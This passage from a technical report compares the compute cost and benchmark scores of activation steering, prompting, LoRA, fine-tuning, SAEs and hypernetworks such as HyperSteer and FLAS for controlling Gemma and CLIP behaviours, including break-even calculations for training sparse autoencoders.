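| Method | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoReFT | 0.701 | 0.722 | 0.777 | 0.764 |
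| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.637 | 0.714 | – | – |
| LoRA | 0.637 | 0.641 | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latent | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Gradient-trained steering vector | 0.072 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 0.008 |

LoReFT, a relative of ReFT-r1, trains low-rank edits to activations. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

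The SAE took by far the most compute to produce, but it scored below the difference-in-means vector at all four sites. The gap was wide at layer 20 of the larger model and small at layer 31. In a concept-by-concept comparison, with ties counted as half a win, the win rate against the SAE latent was 59 percent for the difference-in-means vector and 82 percent for ReFT-r1.

The SAE's low score may come partly from its labels. Wu and colleagues say that the automatic labels often describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts. When they instead chose the latent that best separated the training texts, the average detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917 out of 1, but the steering score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. When Arad and colleagues kept only latents with a measurable effect on output, the average steering score at layer 20 of the larger model rose to 0.546. That average covers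 only the concepts whose latents passed the filter.

ReFT-r1 and the plain gradient-trained vector need similar amounts of compute, but their average scores were 0.543 and 0.026. The gap comes from how each method sets the size of its vector and what its loss rewards. More compute would not have closed it, but Bao and colleagues later raised the plain vector's score by changing how its strength is set.

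The full fine-tuning scores are less certain than the others because they cover only 20 concepts. The lead over LoRA could partly reflect which concepts Wu and colleagues tested.

Prompting scored highest on the larger model and needs almost no up-front compute. A team should therefore test a prompt before spending compute on another method, unless it has a reason to avoid prompts, such as users who try to override them.

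Wu and colleagues also measured how much data ReFT-r1 needs by training it on 6 to 144 examples for each of ten concepts. Scores at the earlier layers rose with more examples, but performance leveled off beyond a certain number. A developer may therefore be able to use fewer than 144 examples per concept, which would proportionally reduce the training compute and the cost of buying the examples.

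### Trained shifts come close to LoRA

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, trained what they call a shift adapter, one constant vector for every layer. On Gemma 2 2B and the 500 concepts from *AXBENCH*, the shift adapter scored 0.867 and rank-8 LoRA scored 0.914. The 95 percent interval for the difference was 0.021 to 0.072, so LoRA's lead was small but unlikely to be chance.

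Gröger and colleagues also tested directions extracted without training. The best, a difference in means added at every layer, scored 0.207. Adding it only at layer 20 scored 0.180, close to the 0.178 that Wu and colleagues found. The other scores are not directly comparable with the earlier table, because Gröger and colleagues used different test instructions and responses of 64 tokens instead of 128.

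The extracted directions failed mainly because the concept rarely appeared in the text. The best one scored above zero on 132 of the 500 concepts, compared with 435 for the shift adapter. The shift adapter did worse on relevance to the instruction, scoring 1.49 out of 2 against 1.73 for the best extracted direction.

A shift adapter has far fewer trainable parameters than LoRA but needs almost as much compute. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, for example, it has 0.04 million and rank-8 LoRA has 9.2 million. Because the shift adapter adds a vector at every layer, training must compute gradients back through nearly the whole model, which takes close to 4N FLOPs per token. In the running example, ten passes over 144 texts would take about 1.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs, a few percent less than LoRA (own estimate).

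Searching for a learning rate adds to both totals. For every concept, Gröger and colleagues trained the shift adapter at six rates and LoRA at four. They chose each concept's rate using the scores on the other 499 concepts, and got the same rate every time. A team with many similar concepts could probably tune on a few and reuse the rate.

Extraction is sometimes enough. On nine other behaviors, averaged over 18 models, the shift adapter scored 0.68 and the best extracted direction scored 0.17. The two scored almost the same for answering in bullet points (0.89 and 0.88), but not for answering in French (0.43 and 0.01). Since extraction takes about a second, a developer can try it first and train only if it fails.

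### The break-even number

A new SAE costs a lot once and little for each behavior, so it could in principle pay for itself over many behaviors. The break-even number is the one-time cost divided by the saving per behavior:

k = F / (c − s)

Here F is the compute for collecting activations and training the SAE, c is the compute another method needs for each behavior, and s is the compute for selecting a latent. The SAE takes less total compute than the other method when there are more than k behaviors.

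For full fine-tuning, F is 1.89 × 10²⁰ and c is 1.56 × 10¹⁶. If selecting a latent takes no compute, k is about 12,000. The next table applies the formula to the other methods and to different ways of counting the compute used for collection.

| Compared with | Collection with full passes | Collection stops at layer 20 | Collection already paid for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 12,000 | 7,000 | 2,900 |
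| LoRA, rank 16 | 18,000 | 10,000 | 4,300 |
| Gradient-trained steering vector | 24,000 | 14,000 | 5,700 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 365,000 | 209,000 | 87,000 |

This report's own estimates use the per-behavior costs from the first table. Training on only 72 texts would double the break-even numbers for full fine-tuning, LoRA and the gradient-trained vector.

An SAE cannot match the difference-in-means vector on compute per behavior if its total includes collecting its own activations. Matching it would require 209,000 or 365,000 behaviors, but the SAE has only 131,072 latents, and many of them will not correspond to a behavior anyone wants.

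The break-even number of 87,000 in the last column is below the number of latents, but it assumes that selecting latents takes no compute. If a developer selects latents by label, labeling the dictionary takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and raises the break-even number to 158,000. Ranking latents on example texts avoids the need for labels but takes 2.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs per behavior. Computing a difference-in-means vector from the same texts takes 2.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs if the pass stops at layer 20, so with this selection method the SAE saves no compute on any behavior (own estimates).

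Counting money instead of FLOPs changes the break-even number, because the example texts cost more than the forward passes. At $2 per GPU-hour, the SAE and its labels cost about $290. A difference-in-means vector costs about $0.009, including $0.008 for texts. The SAE therefore breaks even at about 33,000 vectors, which is fewer than the number of features in its dictionary (own estimate). The FLOP figures are more suitable for a team that already has the texts it needs.

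The strength search for an SAE latent, which involves generating and judging responses at 14 strengths, costs about $0.05, while full fine-tuning costs about $0.03 per behavior, including the texts (own estimates). At those prices, the SAE never breaks even with full fine-tuning unless the developer shortens the search or reuses one strength for many latents.

The formula also doesn't account for how well the controls work. In *AXBENCH*, a team that reached the break-even number against full fine-tuning would have had controls that scored less than a quarter as high as full fine-tuning on layer 20 of the smaller model.

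### Released SAEs, shared collection and discovery

Counting all the compute against one user overstates what SAEs require in some situations. For a team that uses a released SAE, F is zero, and each behavior, including the first, takes about as little compute as a difference-in-means vector. The choice should then depend on which one steers better, and a developer can test both on the same prompts.

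A group deciding whether to train and release an SAE can count behaviors across all users toward the break-even number. If 120 teams each use the SAE for 100 behaviors they would otherwise have handled by fine-tuning, the total is 12,000. Behaviors that the teams would have controlled with a prompt or a difference-in-means vector do not count.

Sharing a collection run among several SAEs lowers F, but not below the compute needed to train each SAE. If five SAEs share one run with full passes, each takes 7.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and the break-even number against full fine-tuning falls from 12,000 to about 4,700 (own estimate). This helps only if the team uses all five. Five SAEs that differ only in sparsity are likely to share many features, so they do not offer five times as many behaviors.

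The strongest reason to train an SAE is that it can reveal features nobody thought to look for, a benefit the formula doesn't include. A steering vector for a known behavior takes little compute, but it can't replace an SAE for an auditor who wants to know what a model might do.

However, a team can find behaviors with one tool and steer the model with another. Wu and colleagues took their concepts from SAE labels and trained supervised vectors for them. Steering worked better with ReFT-r1 for most of the concepts. A team could likewise search a released SAE's labels for behaviors of interest, write example texts for the few that matter, and compute or train a vector for each.

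### Supervised dictionaries with 16,000 concepts

Wu and colleagues scaled this approach up to the size of an SAE. They released example texts for about 16,000 Gemma Scope concepts, along with dictionaries of difference-in-means and ReFT-r1 vectors. Each vector is built for a known concept, so the dictionaries don't need labeling afterwards.

At $0.008 per concept, the texts for 16,000 concepts cost about $128. The table shows the rest of the bill in the running example.

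| Way of controlling 16,000 behaviors | FLOPs | GPU-hours | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means vectors | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 6 | 0.2 GB |
| Gradient-trained steering vectors | 1.3 × 10²⁰ | 88 | 0.2 GB |
| LoRA adapters, rank 16 | 1.7 × 10²⁰ | 117 | 1,700 GB |
| Fully fine-tuned models | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 173 | 288,000 GB |
| One new SAE with 131,072 latents | 1.1–1.9 × 10²⁰ | 75–131 | 4 GB |

All figures are this report's own estimates. A ReFT-r1 vector takes about as much compute to train as a gradient-trained vector, so a dictionary of 16,000 ReFT-r1 vectors takes roughly as much as one SAE. The SAE has eight times as many entries, but the supervised ReFT-r1 vectors cover concepts chosen in advance and scored much higher in the steering tests.

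A difference-in-means dictionary takes at most about a twelfth as much compute as the SAE. Using the same set of texts without the concept for all 16,000 entries would nearly halve the dictionary's total.

At this scale, storage rules out full fine-tuning before compute does. Training 16,000 models takes only a little longer than training the SAE, but storing them takes 288 terabytes.

### A network that writes steering vectors

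A supervised dictionary still needs texts and computation for every new concept. HyperSteer, developed by Sun and colleagues, avoids this by training a second network to produce steering vectors from descriptions. Such a network is called a hypernetwork because its output is used as parameters for another model.

HyperSteer starts as a copy of the steered model with some of the later layers removed. It works in four steps:

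1. The hypernetwork reads a description of the concept, such as an instruction to answer in C++ syntax.
2. In the best version, it also reads the steered model's activations on the user's prompt, through an attention step in each of its layers.
3. A small final network turns the result into a vector of length d.
4. The program adds this vector to the steered model's activations at layer 20.

Training changes all of the hypernetwork's weights and keeps the steered model frozen. The loss is the language-modeling loss on responses that contain the concept, and its gradients flow back through the added vector into the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork for Gemma 2 2B has about as many weights as the steered model.

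To compare training costs, Sun and colleagues trained HyperSteer on between 10 and 16,000 concepts. They stopped each run when its loss on ten of the training concepts matched the best average loss of ReFT-r1, then divided the total compute by the number of concepts. This curve fits their results closely:

teraFLOPs per concept = 87.7 + 1,521 × e^(−0.0034c)

Here c is the number of training concepts. The 666 teraFLOPs for a ReFT-r1 vector stay the same however many concepts there are.

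| Training concepts | HyperSteer, teraFLOPs per concept | ReFT-r1, teraFLOPs per concept |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,560 | 666 |
| 100 | 1,170 | 666 |
| 500 | 370 | 666 |
| 1,000 | 140 | 666 |
| 16,000 | 88 | 666 |

We calculated the HyperSteer values from the published curve. The curve crosses the ReFT-r1 figure at about 280 concepts, far below all of the SAE's break-even numbers. For 16,000 concepts, we estimate a total of 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or about one GPU-hour at the assumed speed, compared with 7.4 GPU-hours for 16,000 ReFT-r1 vectors. These figures probably apply to Gemma 2 2B, so a hypernetwork for the running example's model would take several times as much compute.

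Because of the stopping rule, the HyperSteer figure is lower than the compute needed for a full training run. With 72 texts per concept, 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs covers roughly one pass over the data, while the published settings use three. A full run would take about three times as much compute, or around 260 teraFLOPs per concept, which is still well below ReFT-r1 (own estimates). The curve is also only a fit, and it implies that training on 1,000 concepts takes less total compute than training on 500, which may not hold in practice.

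The rule is also of little use for predicting loss on concepts outside the training set, because it describes loss on concepts the network was trained on. Sun and colleagues tested new concepts separately, after training on the full set.

| Method, steering at layer 20 | 2B, training concepts | 2B, new concepts | 9B, training concepts | 9B, new concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
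| HyperSteer, description and activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.509 | – | 0.630 | – |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

The best version of HyperSteer scored higher on new concepts than ReFT-r1 did on its training concepts, but lower than prompting, which scored 0.762 and 1.091. HyperSteer's scores on new concepts rose by roughly the same amount each time the number of training concepts grew by a fixed factor, so the last gains required thousands of additional concepts.

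Once the network exists, a new concept needs no example texts or training. Processing a 20-token description takes about 10¹¹ FLOPs on the smaller model, thousands of times less than training a ReFT-r1 vector (own estimate). However, the version that reads activations has to produce a new vector for each prompt, so using the control takes back some of the compute saved up front.

Jin and colleagues obtained better results with a smaller network. Their method, FLAS, moves each activation in three steps, and the direction of each step depends on the concept and the current activation. On new concepts, it scored 1.015 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.113 on Gemma 2 9B. It beat prompting on both models, but by only 0.022 on the 9B model. The trainable part has 98 million parameters for the 2B model and 255 million for the 9B model.

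FLAS had to train on many concepts to reach those scores. In tests on the smaller model with 9 to 16,000 training concepts, it overtook prompting somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500 concepts and was still improving at 16,000. A team that wants to control a few dozen behaviors would have to train on thousands of others first, or download a trained network.

For the running example's model, one pass over 72 texts of 118 tokens for each of 16,000 concepts takes about 4.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, or three GPU-hours (own estimate). Most of this compute goes to running the frozen model forward and backward, so the trained network's small size saves more memory than compute. Jin and colleagues used one fixed strength for all concepts, so a new behavior also needs no strength search.

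### Why an SAE can cost less than LoRA for an image model

In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), Chatzoudis, Li and colleagues report the opposite order of compute use for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They trained SAEs on the image encoder of a small version with 87 million parameters and compared the compute per training image with that of fine-tuning.

| Training method | Published billions of FLOPs per image | Trainable parameters |
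|---|---|---|
| SAE on stored activations | 0.014 | 4.7 million |
| SAE, including a forward pass through CLIP | 8.744 | 4.7 million |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 26.365 | 0.6 million |
| Full fine-tuning | 26.188 | 87.5 million |

The LoRA figure looks too high. It is exactly three times the compute of the forward pass with the adapter in place, so it includes weight gradients for the frozen matrices, which LoRA doesn't need. Without them, LoRA takes about 17.6 billion FLOPs per image, and the SAE with its forward pass takes half as much compute as LoRA, not a third (own estimate).

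The SAE in this setup takes little compute to train because it has only 3,072 latents and each activation has only 768 numbers. It also trains on only one token per image, the summary token that CLIP adds to the image's 49 patches. The language model's SAE has 131,072 latents and trains on every token.

Storing the activations increases the SAE's advantage over LoRA with each pass. The SAE needs one forward pass per image, then 0.014 billion FLOPs for every pass over the stored activations. LoRA changes the model as it trains, so it must run the whole encoder on every pass. Over ten passes, the SAE takes about 8.9 billion FLOPs per image and LoRA about 176 billion, a ratio of 20 (own estimates). The summary activations for 50,000 images are easy to store because they take up about 150 MB, compared with 115 terabytes for the language model's SAE.

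The SAE in the running example takes far more compute than LoRA because it processes far more data. It processes 8 billion tokens, while ten passes of LoRA over the example texts process 288,000. Per token, the SAE takes less compute, at 24 billion FLOPs with full passes compared with 36 billion for LoRA. Chatzoudis and colleagues, however, trained their SAEs on the images of one dataset at a time, the same amount of data a fine-tuning run might use.

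Steering with the SAE raised CLIP's accuracy from 61.1 to 64.5 percent on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, without using any labels. On a dataset of bird species, accuracy rose from 51.8 to 52.7 percent. Chatzoudis and colleagues give no accuracy for LoRA or full fine-tuning on these tasks, so their comparison does not show that steering works as well as either.

They did find that choosing better features could add far more. On CIFAR-100, a version of CLIP that splits images into smaller patches reached 85.4 percent when the method picked features using similar images with known labels, up from 64.0 percent without steering. But steering without the SAE, using only the difference between average embeddings of the same images, reached 84.1 percent, so most of the gain came from the labeled images.

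A small SAE may also need retraining for each task. When Chatzoudis and colleagues trained one SAE on three datasets together, it still helped on CIFAR-100 but lowered accuracy on the bird dataset by 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the version of CLIP. The SAE had reconstructed the bird activations poorly. In that case, a team has to train a new SAE for each dataset, and any compute saved over LoRA has to come from how little each training run uses instead of from reusing one SAE.
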